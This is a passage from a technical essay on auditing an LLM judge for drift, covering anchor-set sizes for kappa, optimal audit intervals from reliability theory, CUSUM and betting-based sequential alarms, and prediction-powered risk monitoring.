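where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side passes items. In the coding example, Pₒ is 0.90 and Pₑ is 0.7 × 0.68 + 0.3 × 0.32 = 0.572, so κ is about 0.77.

If humans passed half the items in an anchor set, Pₑ is 0.5 whatever verdicts the judge gives, so κ = 2Pₒ − 1. A change of 0.05 in kappa is then a change of 2.5 percentage points in agreement, which is less than one item out of 30 and just over one out of 50. With 30 items, a single changed verdict moves kappa by 0.067 and triggers a warning.

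Judges also change some verdicts for no apparent reason. Li had three judges grade the same 100 code changes twice, and they repeated 86% to 91% of their verdicts. The same formula applies, with *d* now the change in whether the judge agrees with the human label. Its variance is roughly the share of verdicts that change. If 10% change, detecting a change of 0.05 in kappa takes 2.487² × 0.10 / 0.025², or about 990 items. With 50 items, the smallest change in kappa the team can detect with 80% power is about 0.22.

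False alarms are just as serious a problem. With 50 items and a judge that randomly changes 10% of its verdicts, the paper's rule would produce at least a warning about half the time and a "stop" about a quarter of the time, even though the judge is the same. With 100 items, the figures are about 42% and 15%.

These calculations may be too pessimistic, because Camuffo and colleagues take majority votes over repeated calls, which removes some of the random changes. In the best case, the judge is perfectly repeatable and every changed verdict is a new mistake. A drop of 0.05 in kappa then means 2.5% of verdicts have changed. An anchor set of 30 items has a 53% chance of including at least one changed verdict, and a set of 50 has a 72% chance. But one changed verdict out of 50 lowers kappa by only 0.04, which counts as a pass, so with 50 items the rule would detect the drop only 36% of the time.

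An anchor set of 30 to 50 items is therefore large enough to catch a badly broken judge, but not a change of 0.05. A larger set costs less than an audit of the same size, because the team pays for the human labels once and then pays only for the judge to regrade the items.

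## How often to audit: weighing audit cost against undetected drift

Auditing less often saves money on reviewers, but the team may then rely for longer on a judge that has stopped working. Engineers faced this problem long before AI, with equipment that can fail unnoticed. A hospital's standby generator can be broken for months before a power cut reveals it, but testing it every day would waste money. The theory for timing such tests applies to audits with almost no changes.

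### The square-root rule

Suppose that breaks are sudden, every audit detects any break that has occurred, and the team then repairs the judge at once. Let K be the cost of an audit, T the number of days between audits, λ the average number of breaks per day (unrelated to the λ in PPI++), and c the loss for each day a break goes undetected. In the coding example, K is $20,000, λ is 0.005, or one break every 200 days on average, and c is $2,000. The agent could, for example, complete 1,000 tasks a day, with a broken judge passing 50 more bad results a day than before, each of which costs $40 to fix later.

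Audits cost K/T per day. A break can come at any point between two audits, so on average it goes undetected for about T/2 days and costs cT/2. With λ breaks a day, the total cost per day is about

K/T + cλT/2.

The first term falls as the interval gets longer and the second rises. Their sum is lowest where they are equal, which gives

T = √(2K/(cλ)).

For the coding team this is √(40,000/10), or 63 days. The team would spend $316 a day on audits and lose the same amount to undetected breaks, a total of about $632 a day.

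Because of the square root, the interval changes less than the quantities it depends on. The team should audit half as often if an audit costs four times as much, and twice as often if breaks are four times as common. *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of the textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, points out that shops use the same formula to decide how much stock to order at a time. They weigh the fixed cost of placing an order against the cost of storing goods.

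### The exact condition

The rule is an approximation. Barlow, Hunter and Proschan worked out exact inspection schedules in 1963, and their theory leads to a short equation for breaks that occur at a constant rate.

At a constant rate, a working judge gets through an interval of T days without breaking with probability e^(−λT). The team therefore needs 1/(1 − e^(−λT)) audits on average, up to and including the one that finds the break. Each audit costs K and marks the end of another T days. The judge works for 1/λ of those days on average and is broken for the rest, so the expected cost up to detection is

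(K + cT)/(1 − e^(−λT)) − c/λ.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition for the best interval:

e^(λT) − 1 − λT = λK/c.

In the coding example, the right side is 0.05, so λT is 0.300 and T is 60 days. This interval is a little shorter than 63 days, mainly because the first break in an interval is slightly more likely to come early than late. With audits every 60 days, a break therefore goes undetected for 31.5 days on average instead of 30.

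This condition minimises the cost of a single cycle, from a working judge to the discovery that it has broken. A team that repairs the judge and carries on may prefer to minimise its cost per day over many cycles. If we leave out the cost of repairs, the condition in *Inspection Policies* becomes

1 − (1 + λT)e^(−λT) = λK/c,

and the best interval is 71 days. It is longer because a judge that is already broken can't break again, so there are fewer than λ breaks per calendar day. The choice between the three answers hardly matters, though. By the exact cost per day, the team would pay $605 with audits every 60 days, $602 with 63 and $598 with 71.

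The break rate may also vary over time, for instance if a judge is more likely to break in the weeks after its vendor releases a new model. To allow for this, *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* treats the number of checks per day as continuously variable. If h(t) is the break rate at time t for a judge that is still working, the best interval around that time is about √(2K/(c·h(t))). In a month when breaks are four times as likely as usual, the best interval is therefore half as long.

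This shortcut costs little. Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, compared it with the exact schedule for equipment that rarely fails when new and lasts 200 days on average, where a check costs as much as 20 days of undetected failure. (The paper leaves the unit of time open, and I use days only for illustration.)

The exact schedule puts the first check after 123 days and the second 77 days later, and the gaps keep shrinking. The shortcut puts the first check after 114 days, and its total cost is less than 0.5% higher.

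### Audits that miss breaks

Real audits miss some breaks. If each audit detects a break with probability p, its power, the first audit after a break comes T/2 days later on average. The team needs 1/p audits on average to detect the break, so there are 1/p − 1 further intervals to wait. The mean undetected time is

T/2 + (1/p − 1)T = T(1/p − 1/2),

and the best interval becomes

T = √( K / (cλ(1/p − 1/2)) ).

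Kaio and Osaki derive the same factor differently. At 80% power, the factor is 0.75 instead of 0.5, which shortens the coding team's audit interval from 63 days to 52. A break then goes undetected for about 39 days on average, and the total cost rises from $632 to $775 a day.

The calculation assumes that each audit has an independent chance of finding the break, which may be too optimistic. If a team compares every audit with the same baseline and that baseline is two points too low, every audit will be less likely to detect a judge that has become too lenient. If the reviewers can't see a certain kind of mistake, more audits by the same reviewers won't find it.

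The team knows that the judge works at the start, but when audits can miss breaks, it can't be as sure after a clean audit. Kaio and Osaki show that the first interval should therefore be longer than the later ones. In one of their examples, where inspections miss 10% of failures, the best schedule has a first interval of 15.1 time units and later ones of 13.4. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives exact schedules for a wider range of cases, including tests that take time.

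### Choosing size and interval together

For each audit size, the formula above gives the best interval, and the lowest cost per day is

2√( Kcλ(1/p − 1/2) ).

The table compares four audit sizes in the coding example, where each item costs $80 and the judge has become five points too lenient. It assumes that each audit has a 5% chance of a false alarm and that the team knows the normal gap. The last two columns add $6,000 per audit, which covers $5,000 for setup and $1,000 for the expected cost of investigating false alarms (5% of $20,000).

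| Items | Power | Best interval | Cost per day | Best interval with $6,000 added | Cost per day with $6,000 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 22% | 8 days | $623 | 14 days | $1,166 |
| 125 | 55% | 28 days | $726 | 35 days | $918 |
| 250 | 80% | 52 days | $775 | 59 days | $883 |
| 500 | 97% | 87 days | $922 | 93 days | $988 |

When each audit's full cost is counted, 250 items is the best of the four sizes. Anything from 200 to 300 comes within about 1% of the minimum cost, so the team needn't calculate the size precisely. If only the cost of reviews is counted, the smallest audit looks best, even though its power is only 22% (a rough figure for so few items). But with a 5% false-alarm rate and an audit every eight days, the team would get a false alarm about every 150 days, more often than the judge really breaks.

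This way of choosing a plan goes back to the statistician Acheson Duncan, who applied it to factory control charts in 1956. A factory measures a small sample of its product at regular intervals and looks for a fault whenever the sample average falls outside set limits. Duncan showed how to choose the sample size, the interval and the limits together so that the factory's average net income is close to its maximum. *An Algorithm for the Determination of the Economic Design of X-Charts* (Goel, Jain and Wu, 1968) gives a method for finding the exact optimum of Duncan's model and the cost of departing from it.

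In Duncan's approach, the team also chooses the false-alarm rate, and the usual 5% may be a poor choice. If the coding team allows 10% in its audits of 250 items, power rises to 89%. The expected cost of false alarms doubles to $2,000 per audit, but the total cost falls from $883 to about $821 a day. For audits of this size, 5% would be about right if a false alarm cost $200,000, perhaps because it would lead the team to withdraw a working product.

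The figures above assume a five-point shift. If the judge instead becomes only two points too lenient, it passes 20 extra bad results a day, at a loss of $800 a day. An audit of 250 items has only a 26% chance of detecting this shift. With an audit every 52 days, the team would take about 173 days on average to detect it and would lose $138,000, compared with $77,000 for the five-point shift. The smaller shift costs more in total because it goes undetected for so much longer, at least if the team evaluates each audit separately.

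Detecting drift saves money only if the team acts on it. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, followed an AI agent that conducts job interviews, which human reviewers scored about every two weeks from March to August 2026. In that time the company released only three changes to the agent's behaviour. If a repair always takes ten days after an alarm, the delay adds the same cost at every audit interval, so the best interval doesn't change. But if repairs can go out only with a release every two months, the team gains little from several audits between releases. It would do better to run one audit before each release, early enough to act on the result.

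### Gradual drift

A relation can also change slowly, as users bring new kinds of work or reviewers' expectations rise. A team then has to decide how long an old result remains accurate enough to use. *MLDemon* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2022) studies this problem for a classifier whose accuracy a team can check only by asking an expert for labels. For a judge that answers "pass" or "fail", accuracy is how often it agrees with the reviewers.

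Suppose accuracy can change by at most Δ from one item to the next, and the team wants to know it to within about ε. An estimate with an error of about ε takes roughly 1/ε² labels. Accuracy then needs at least ε/Δ items to move by another ε, so the team can use the estimate for about that long before it needs a new one. The share of items that need labels is therefore about

(1/ε²) / (ε/Δ) = Δ/ε³.

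Suppose the coding agent completes 1,000 tasks a day and the judge's agreement with reviewers can change by at most 0.05 percentage points a day. To track that agreement to within about five points, the team needs about 400 reviews every 100 days, or four a day, at a daily cost of $320. Tracking it to within 2.5 points takes 1,600 reviews every 50 days, or 32 a day, at a daily cost of $2,560. Halving the tolerance multiplies the cost by eight because each estimate needs four times as many reviews and is useful for half as long.

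These numbers leave out constants and may be too high. At 90% agreement, 400 reviews give a standard error of only 1.5 points. The cubic growth is harder to avoid. Ginart and colleagues prove in Lemma 4.2 that auditing at fixed intervals keeps the average error at about ε with a label rate of Δ/ε³, apart from a logarithmic factor. In the worst case, no other method can make the rate grow more slowly, including their own MLDemon, which uses signals from unlabelled data to decide when to ask for labels.

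The team can also choose the tolerance by cost. If a label costs a, measured in the same units as the error, the total cost per item is about

L = aΔ/ε³ + ε.

The total is lowest when ε = (3aΔ)^(1/4), and this minimum is proportional to Δ^(1/4). If drift becomes 16 times as fast, the minimum only doubles. To reach it, the team should accept twice the error and audit eight times as often, with a quarter as many labels in each audit. Ginart and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the exponent of 1/4 in the worst case.

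The team may need much less auditing if it only wants to know whether accuracy is above some threshold. If agreement is 90%, the threshold is 80% and drift is at most 0.05 points a day, agreement can't fall below the threshold for at least 200 days. Ginart and colleagues show that if accuracy drifts up and down at random, a method that waits longer between checks when accuracy is far from the threshold needs an average label rate of only about Δ/ε². They count an error only when the team puts accuracy on the wrong side of the threshold, and they give it more weight the further accuracy is from the threshold.

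Zhang and Esposito also model drift as random movement, but describe it by its variance per week, q. If the cost of relying on an outdated estimate is κ times the variance of its error, an interval of h weeks adds κqh/2 to the average weekly cost. Together with the cost of evaluation, K/h, this gives the best interval

h = √(2K/(κq)),

provided the sampling error is small compared with the drift. It is the square-root rule again, with κq in place of cλ. Random drift is usually slower than the worst case, since its ups and downs partly cancel, but it makes precision even more expensive. It takes only a quarter as long to move half as far, so halving the tolerance multiplies the label rate by 16.

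Their interview data give some idea of how quickly an evaluation can go out of date. The researchers estimated q from 2,611 scored recordings in 14 batches, using the movement in scores that the company's release records didn't explain. After about five weeks without a new evaluation, the uncertainty was as large as the biggest change in score around any release. The 95% interval for that time runs from one week to 21, which is too wide to be of much use for setting a schedule. The researchers were measuring changes in the agent itself, and the gap between a judge and human reviewers may change at a different speed.

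Most of the change in the researchers' main score came in a few sudden steps, including one in late May, when the company had released nothing. After accounting for those steps, they found no sign of further drift, but they had too few batches to rule it out. The rate of critical failures seemed to change more gradually. The formula for sudden breaks may therefore better describe the main score.

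When drift is slow, a team can pool labels from several weeks. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) has a rule for how far back to go. To an upper bound on the error rate, it adds the maximum drift per period multiplied by the average age of the labels. With a delay of d periods before labels arrive and W periods of labels, the average age is

d + (W − 1)/2.

Suppose the coding team reviews 50 items a week, gets the results two weeks later and allows for a drift of 0.35 points a week. With a simple 95% margin for sampling error, one week of labels leaves an uncertainty of 7.7 points, eight weeks leave 4.4 and 26 weeks leave 6.4. Past eight weeks or so, including older labels adds more uncertainty from drift than it removes from sampling error. The team should decide how many weeks of labels to use before it sees the errors, because trying several periods and keeping the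 most favourable would make the result look more certain than it is.

### When the break rate and the loss are guesses

A team knows roughly what an audit costs, but it may have little idea of λ or c. Fortunately, the square-root rule tolerates large mistakes. If the team uses an interval r times the best one, its cost is

(r + 1/r)/2

times the minimum. Overestimating λ by a factor of two makes the interval 1.41 times too short and raises the cost by 6%. An error by a factor of four raises it by 25%, and one by a factor of ten by 74%. Errors in c have the same effect, because only the product cλ matters. If the team guesses twice the true break rate and half the true loss, the interval is still right.

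Underestimating the risk costs more in dollars than overestimating it. Suppose the coding team audits every 52 days because it expects a break every 200 days. It pays about $66 a day more than it needs to if breaks come every 100 days, and $33 a day more if they come every 400.

Teams that rent a judge from a vendor have some public evidence on how often the underlying model changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, each an address at which a provider serves a particular model. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and compared the probabilities of the first token of the reply. They found 37 suspected changes over a combined 42.8 years of observation, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate ranged from zero at OpenAI, over a combined 6.9 years, to 2.2 per endpoint per year at Fireworks.

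*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a later study that used a different test, found more changes. It detected lasting changes at eight of 53 endpoints in 23 days, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. One provider's public records confirmed that it had replaced a model with an entirely different one. The study covered only inexpensive endpoints, so its rate may not apply to the models that teams use as judges.

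If every such change broke the coding team's judge and audits had 80% power, the best interval would be 75 days at the lower rate and 45 days at the higher one. In either case, a 58-day interval would raise the total cost only about 3% above the minimum. The true λ could be lower than these rates, because many model changes would barely affect a judge's grades, or higher, because a judge can also drift away from the reviewers when its model hasn't changed.

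The team's own audits are better evidence, though they accumulate slowly. Suppose 12 audits at intervals of 60 days have found three breaks, and the team repaired the judge each time. If the audits rarely miss a break, the share of intervals with one should be about 1 − e^(−λT). Solving for λ with k breaks in m audits gives

λ = −ln(1 − k/m)/T.

The estimated break rate here is 0.0048 a day, or one break every 209 days. Dividing three breaks by 720 days would give one every 240 days, which underestimates the rate because the judge couldn't break again while it was already broken. The team should count only breaks it has confirmed, since 12 audits with a 5% false-alarm rate produce 0.6 false alarms on average when nothing is wrong.

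Three breaks are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% interval runs from one break every 71 days to one every 1,060 days or so, and the audit interval that minimizes cost ranges accordingly from 31 to 119 days. But the team could keep its interval of 60 days, which costs about a quarter more than the minimum at either extreme and less in between.

A run of clean results is limited evidence that a team can audit less often. Two years without a break are consistent with one break every 243 days, by the rule of 3/n from the previous section. The best interval for that rate is 57 days. A team can change its estimate gradually by starting with an imaginary record, say one break in 200 days, and adding its own results to it. After two clean years, the estimate would be one break in 930 days, and the best interval would rise from 52 days to 111. If the team instead had three breaks in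 720 days, the estimate would be four breaks in 920 days, and the best interval would be 55 days.

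## Combining successive audits into one alarm

A team that audits every two months runs about twelve audits in two years. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%,

so the team is almost as likely as not to repair a judge that never broke. Testing more often makes this worse. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) warns that a developer who repeats a fixed-size test as labels arrive, and stops at the first significant result, raises too many false alarms.

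Testing each batch separately can raise a false alarm even when the system is within its limit. GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of PPI Mean Monitoring*, a simulation from a Python library for monitoring AI systems, keeps the true error rate at 30% through 100 batches, five points below the alarm threshold. It allows a 20% chance of a false alarm over the whole run. Testing each batch separately pushed the false alarm rate above 20% before the run ended, while the rate stayed close to zero for two monitors that combined the batches.

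A stricter limit for each audit would reduce false alarms but make drift harder to detect. To keep the chance of any false alarm in twelve audits at 5%, the team could allow only a 0.43% chance per audit. In the coding example, an audit of 250 items would then detect a five-point shift 45% of the time instead of 80%, and a two-point shift 5% of the time instead of 26%. The team would also still judge each audit alone, so three slightly bad results in a row would not raise an alarm.

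### Three rules on one series

To keep the numbers small, suppose reviewers check only 50 of the judge's grades in each audit. The judge's error rate is normally 10%, or five in 50, but doubles to 20% after the fourth audit. The table gives invented results for eight audits, with a running sum and a stake that the next paragraphs explain.

| Audit | Errors in 50 | Running sum | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
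| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 9 | 2 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 8 | 3 | 0.85 |
| 7 | 11 | **7** | 6.8 |
| 8 | 9 | 9 | **24** |

The simplest rule is a fixed limit on each audit, which the engineer Walter Shewhart introduced for factories around 1930. *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* (Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall, 2024) gives the usual limit as three standard deviations from the expected result, which produces a false alarm about 0.3% of the time if the results follow a normal distribution. Here the expected result is five errors and the standard deviation is √(50 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 2.1 errors, so the team raises an alarm at 12 errors. No audit in the series reaches 12, although all four results after the break are well above five.

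The statistician E. S. Page proposed a running sum in 1954, now known as CUSUM. If x_t is the number of errors in audit t, the sum is

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k).

The allowance k lies between the normal result and the one the team wants to detect, here between 5 and 10. With k = 7, an ordinary audit lowers the sum and a result above 7 raises it. The sum never falls below zero, so a long run of good results can't push it low enough to hide a later break. If the team raises an alarm when the sum reaches 6, the alarm comes at the seventh audit, when the sum goes from 3 to 7.

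With these settings, both rules raise a false alarm about once every 300 audits. If the error rate rises to 20%, the fixed limit takes 3.5 audits on average to detect the change and CUSUM takes 2.6. If it rises only to 16%, they take 10.8 and 5.6. The statistical software company JMP publishes a comparison for its default settings. The fixed limit takes 44 samples on average to detect a shift of one standard error and CUSUM takes 10.4, even though CUSUM also raises fewer false alarms. For a shift of three standard errors, the fixed limit is slightly faster (2 samples against 2.57).

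A two-point shift in the coding example is about one standard error of a 250-item audit. With the strict limit of 0.43%, the team would need 19 audits on average to detect it, while a CUSUM with the same false-alarm rate would need about eight. Even with the CUSUM, detection would take more than a year on average, because the audits are 52 days apart.

Zwetsloot and colleagues point out that CUSUM was not designed to detect shifts of every size efficiently. The audit team has to choose k for the smallest shift it cares about. Zwetsloot and colleagues also support the common advice to run a fixed limit alongside CUSUM, because the fixed limit is better at catching a single very bad result.

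The last column of the table comes from a *betting process*. The team starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets, item by item, that the judge is wrong more often than some limit τ. After each reviewed item, it multiplies the stake by

1 + λ(loss − τ).

The loss is 1 if the judge was wrong and 0 if it was right, and λ is the size of the bet (not the break rate from the previous section). With τ = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, each error multiplies the stake by 1.45 and each correct grade multiplies it by 0.95. An audit with five errors multiplies the stake by 1.45⁵ × 0.95⁴⁵, or 0.64, and an audit with 11 errors multiplies it by about 8. The team raises an alarm when the stake reaches 1/α, which is 20 if α is 5%. In the series this happens at the eighth audit.

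### Why the team can look as often as it likes

The betting process is slower than CUSUM here. Unlike CUSUM, though, it guarantees that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays at or below 5%, even if the team checks the stake after every audit or every item.

If the judge's true error rate is exactly τ, the average factor is 1 + λ(τ − τ) = 1, so the game is fair. If the error rate is lower, the average factor is below 1 and the team loses on average. Choosing when to stop can't make a fair or losing game profitable on average, so the team's average final stake is at most 1 under any stopping rule. Suppose the team stops when its stake reaches 20, and this happens with probability p. The average final stake is then at least 20p, so p can't be more than 1/20.

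This result is Ville's inequality, which *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) presents as a version of Markov's inequality that holds at all times simultaneously. Markov's inequality bounds the chance that the stake is above 20 at one moment chosen in advance, while Ville's bounds the chance that it is ever above 20. An ordinary test at the 5% level limits the chance of a false alarm only at one moment chosen in advance.

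*The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) allows the inputs to change in any way, provided that the expected loss on the next item, given everything so far, is no higher than τ. The team can change the bet, λ, as it goes along, as long as it sets λ before seeing each result. The method does need the right τ. If the judge's normal error rate is 13% and the team has set τ at 10%, the process can raise an alarm about a judge that hasn't changed.

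The choice of λ affects how quickly the team detects drift, though not the guarantee. With λ = 0.5, the stake grows in the long run only if the error rate is above about 12.1%. The best bet against a new error rate r is

λ = (r − τ) / (τ(1 − τ)),

or 1.11 for a rise from 10% to 20%. Each error then doubles the stake and each correct grade costs a ninth of it. This larger bet grows a third faster at a 20% error rate, but it loses money in the long run at any rate below 14.5%. A team that doesn't know how large the drift will be can divide its stake among several values of λ and add up the results, which is still a fair game.

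The threshold of 1/α is stricter than necessary for a team that looks only a limited number of times. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) derives an exact expression for the difference. If a team fixes the number of looks in advance and can calculate its terms, it can use a lower threshold and detect drift sooner.

### Two ways to limit false alarms

A 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm is a very strong guarantee for a monitor that may run for years, but it delays detection. The stake in the table shrank to 0.11 during four ordinary audits, so after the break it had to recover that loss before it could rise above its starting value. If 24 audits with five errors each had come first, the stake would have been about 0.00002, and it would then have needed nine audits with ten errors each to reach 20.

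The alternative is to control the *average run length*, the average time until a false alarm when nothing has changed. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, show how to turn any betting process into a monitor of this kind. In effect, a new gambler starts with a stake of 1 at every audit, and the team watches either the total of all the stakes or the largest one. If G_t is the factor by which audit t multiplies a stake, the largest one is

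M_t = G_t · max(1, M_(t−1)).

If the team raises an alarm when M_t reaches A, the average time to a false alarm is at least A audits. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, a 2026 paper, explains the difference between the original process and the restarting version in terms of a budget, which is fixed at 1 for the original and grows in proportion to elapsed time for the restarting version.

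In the invented series, M_t is 63 after the seventh audit and 219 after the eighth, so with A = 100 the alarm again comes at the eighth audit. But the length of the quiet period before the break no longer matters. After 24 ordinary audits, it would take three audits with ten errors each to raise the alarm, instead of nine such audits.

Taking logarithms turns the formula for M_t into CUSUM, because multiplication becomes addition and max(1, ·) becomes max(0, ·). If the team uses the best bet against a 20% error rate, the logarithm of M_t rises when an audit has more than about 7.3 errors in 50 and falls when it has fewer, which is close to the table's allowance of seven. Unlike Page's rule, the betting version gives the team a threshold with a guarantee even if the team doesn't know the exact distribution of ordinary results.

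A rule can have a good average run length even if it often raises a false alarm at once, provided it otherwise stays silent for decades. For the restarting rules, Cao excludes this by proving that the chance of a false alarm in the first m steps is at most m/A. With A = 100, that chance is at most 12% over twelve audits. The team would need A = 240 to lower the bound to 5%.

Shin and colleagues also describe a compromise in which each new gambler gets a smaller stake, so that all the stakes together total at most 1. This restores the limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The delay still has no upper limit, but it typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the break, much more slowly than with a single stake.

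For a judge in continuous use, average run length is usually the better target, because a team that monitors for years can tolerate an occasional false alarm. Controlling the chance of ever raising a false alarm suits a trial with an end date, or an alarm that would lead to a product being withdrawn. Researchers mostly set the average run length at 200 or 370 samples by convention, but Zwetsloot and colleagues advise choosing it based on the consequences of false alarms and missed alarms.

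### Waiting and gathering evidence

Detection delay is the time from a break until reviewers first look at new items, plus the time it takes for the evidence in those items to build up to an alarm.

The evidence part takes about

log(A) / kl(r, τ)

labels, using natural logarithms. A is the alarm threshold of the restarting process, so the average number of labels before a false alarm is at least A if the team updates the process after each label. The judge's error rate after the break is r, and τ is the highest rate the team accepts. The last quantity measures how easy it is to tell the two rates apart:

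kl(r, τ) = r log(r/τ) + (1 − r) log((1 − r)/(1 − τ)).

Here kl(r, τ) is the KL divergence between the two error rates r and τ. With the best bet, the logarithm of the stake grows by kl(r, τ) per label on average, so the stake takes about log(A) / kl(r, τ) labels to grow from 1 to A. Cao proves that when A is large, no rule with the same control over early false alarms needs substantially fewer labels.

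If the error rate rises from 10% to 20%, kl(r, τ) is 0.0444. With A = 1,000, the team needs 6.91/0.0444, or about 156 labels. If it labels a fixed 1% of items, the alarm comes after about 15,600 items, or 16 days of the coding agent's work.

The number of labels needed depends far more on the size of the drift than on the strictness of the threshold. A rise to 30% takes 45 labels to detect, a rise to 15% takes about 565, and a rise to 12% takes about 3,300. Making A ten times as large makes false alarms ten times as rare but increases the 156 labels only to 207. A team that collects labels steadily can therefore be strict about false alarms.

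These figures are for grades that are either right or wrong. If reviewers give partial marks between 0 and 1, evidence builds up at least as fast for the same average loss, according to a result in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026).

A team that labels every hundredth item waits at most 99 items for the first new label, which is short compared with the 15,600 items it takes to collect the 156 labels it needs. Cao proves that when labels are scarce, no rule that schedules them from past labels alone can avoid a wait of this order of magnitude. If the team instead audits 250 items every 60 days, one audit provides more than 156 labels, so nearly all of the delay is the wait for the next audit.

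### A few large audits or a steady trickle

Instead of having 250 items reviewed every 60 days, the coding team could have about four reviewed every day and add the results to a CUSUM. The two plans cost about the same, counting only the reviews, and the table compares their average delays. The 250-item audit raises an alarm at 34 errors. I tuned the CUSUM to detect a rise to 15% and set its threshold so that each plan gives a false alarm about once every four years. The CUSUM delays are approximate.

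| Error rate after the break | 250 items every 60 days | About four items a day |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 49 days | 56 days |
| 20% | 30 days | 23 days |
| 30% | 30 days | 10 days |

The large audit detects a five-point rise slightly faster because all 250 of its labels reflect the judge's behavior that day, whereas the trickle takes two months to collect as many. Most of those labels are unnecessary for detecting a larger change, yet the team still waits an average of 30 days for them. The trickle takes only days to detect a judge that has failed badly.

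Research on factories favours small, frequent samples more clearly. Reynolds and Stoumbos (2004), in *Control Charts and the Efficient Allocation of Sampling Resources*, held the number of measurements per hour fixed and compared taking them singly or in groups for detecting lasting shifts, brief shifts and slow drifts. They concluded that, overall, single measurements work best, combined with a CUSUM or a similar chart that gives recent results more weight. Fixed limits worked best with groups, but even then they were worse in almost every respect except simplicity. Large audits do better in the coding example, partly because 250 items is about the right size for detecting a five-point shift.

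Set-up costs can reverse the result. JMP's manual quotes a textbook by Montgomery that recommends groups for CUSUM only where there is "some significant economy of scale" or another valid reason. The coding team has such an economy because it pays $5,000 to set up each audit. If it had to recruit and brief reviewers for every four items, checking four items a day would be very expensive. But if its own engineers can do the checks as part of their normal work, there may be almost no set-up cost.

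A team can also keep its large audits and feed their results into a CUSUM. This helps detect shifts too small for a single audit to catch, but it doesn't shorten the wait for the next audit.

### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

None of these rules uses the judge's grades on items that nobody has reviewed. Zhang and colleagues' prediction-powered risk monitoring includes these grades by estimating the error rate at each step with the prediction-powered estimator. It then averages all the estimates since monitoring began and subtracts a margin to get a lower bound on the average error rate so far.

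Like the betting process, this lower bound can be checked constantly, because it holds at every step simultaneously with probability 1 − δ_T. An upper bound on the original error rate holds with probability 1 − δ_S. The monitor raises an alarm only when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the tolerance, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T, however inaccurate the judge's grades are.

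Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, that answered questions from several public benchmarks. At each step the monitor received one question with its correct answer and 15 questions with labels from another model. From step 200, the researchers switched to harder questions, chosen because a larger model had got them wrong. The average error rate since the start passed the limit at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at around step 500, and a version that used only the true labels did so at around step 530.

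The 15 extra questions per step cut the delay after step 280 by 12%, from about 250 steps to 220. Better labels helped more. The alarm came at step 509 on average with the weakest of five labelling models, and at step 450 with GPT-4.1. These figures are for a version that continually adjusts how much weight it gives to the cheap labels, which raised the alarm 11 to 21 steps earlier than a fixed weight did. In the researchers' simulations without harmful drift, the false alarm rate stayed below the target at every step.

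The benefit is modest partly because the correction for the cheap labels can push a single estimate below 0 or above 1, and the method has to widen its margin to cover that larger range. Cheap labels speed up detection only if they reduce the noise enough to offset the wider margin. In a test on images with an inaccurate labelling model, the adjustable version did about as well as true labels alone, and the fixed-weight version could do worse.

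The main experiments had a true label at every step, so they resemble a trickle of labels more than occasional audits. Zhang and colleagues also describe a version for labels that arrive only every k steps. Between labels, it relies on a bound from unlabelled data, and that bound requires an assumption about how often the cheap signal is wrong. Drift like the broken library in World B could violate that assumption without changing any of the cheap data.

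A more serious limitation for long-running systems is that the method tests the average error rate since monitoring began. The researchers chose this deliberately, because they wanted to detect lasting deterioration, but it makes the monitor slow to respond to a late change. If the error rate jumps by Δ after step ν, the average has risen by only Δ(t − ν)/t at step t. It passes a tolerance of ε at

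t = νΔ/(Δ − ε).

In the language-model experiment, the average passed the limit 80 steps after the questions became harder. If the same sudden jump had come at step 2,000 instead of step 200, the average would have taken 800 steps to pass the limit, and the monitor would have needed still more time to confirm it. When the jump is twice the tolerance, a monitor that has run for a year without drift needs another year before the average reaches the limit. A team can avoid this delay by restarting the monitor regularly, say every three months, but each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm. With the 25% allowance that Zhang and colleagues used in most of their experiments, four independent runs a year have up to a 68% chance of at least one false alarm.

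## Letting the cheap evaluation decide when to audit

If a team audits every 60 days, a judge can break weeks before the next audit. In the meantime, data from the cheap evaluation sometimes show a change, such as agent tasks that look different from last month's or a shift in the distribution of the judge's scores. In a *triggered audit*, the team runs the full evaluation in response to such a signal, regardless of the schedule.

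Triggers could save money by avoiding audits when there is no drift, and could shorten the wait for an audit when there is. But they can't detect a drift that leaves the cheap data unchanged, like the broken library in World B. A team usually doesn't know how many of its drifts are of that kind, so it doesn't know how far it can rely on triggers.

### Auditing only when the data look unusual

The simplest design has no schedule. In *request-and-reverify*, which Yu and colleagues proposed in 2018, a monitor compares a classifier's confidence scores on a batch of recent inputs with its scores on a batch from around the last audit. If the two sets of scores differ by more than a set threshold, the team buys labels for a new batch and updates its estimate of the classifier's accuracy. Otherwise, it keeps the old estimate.

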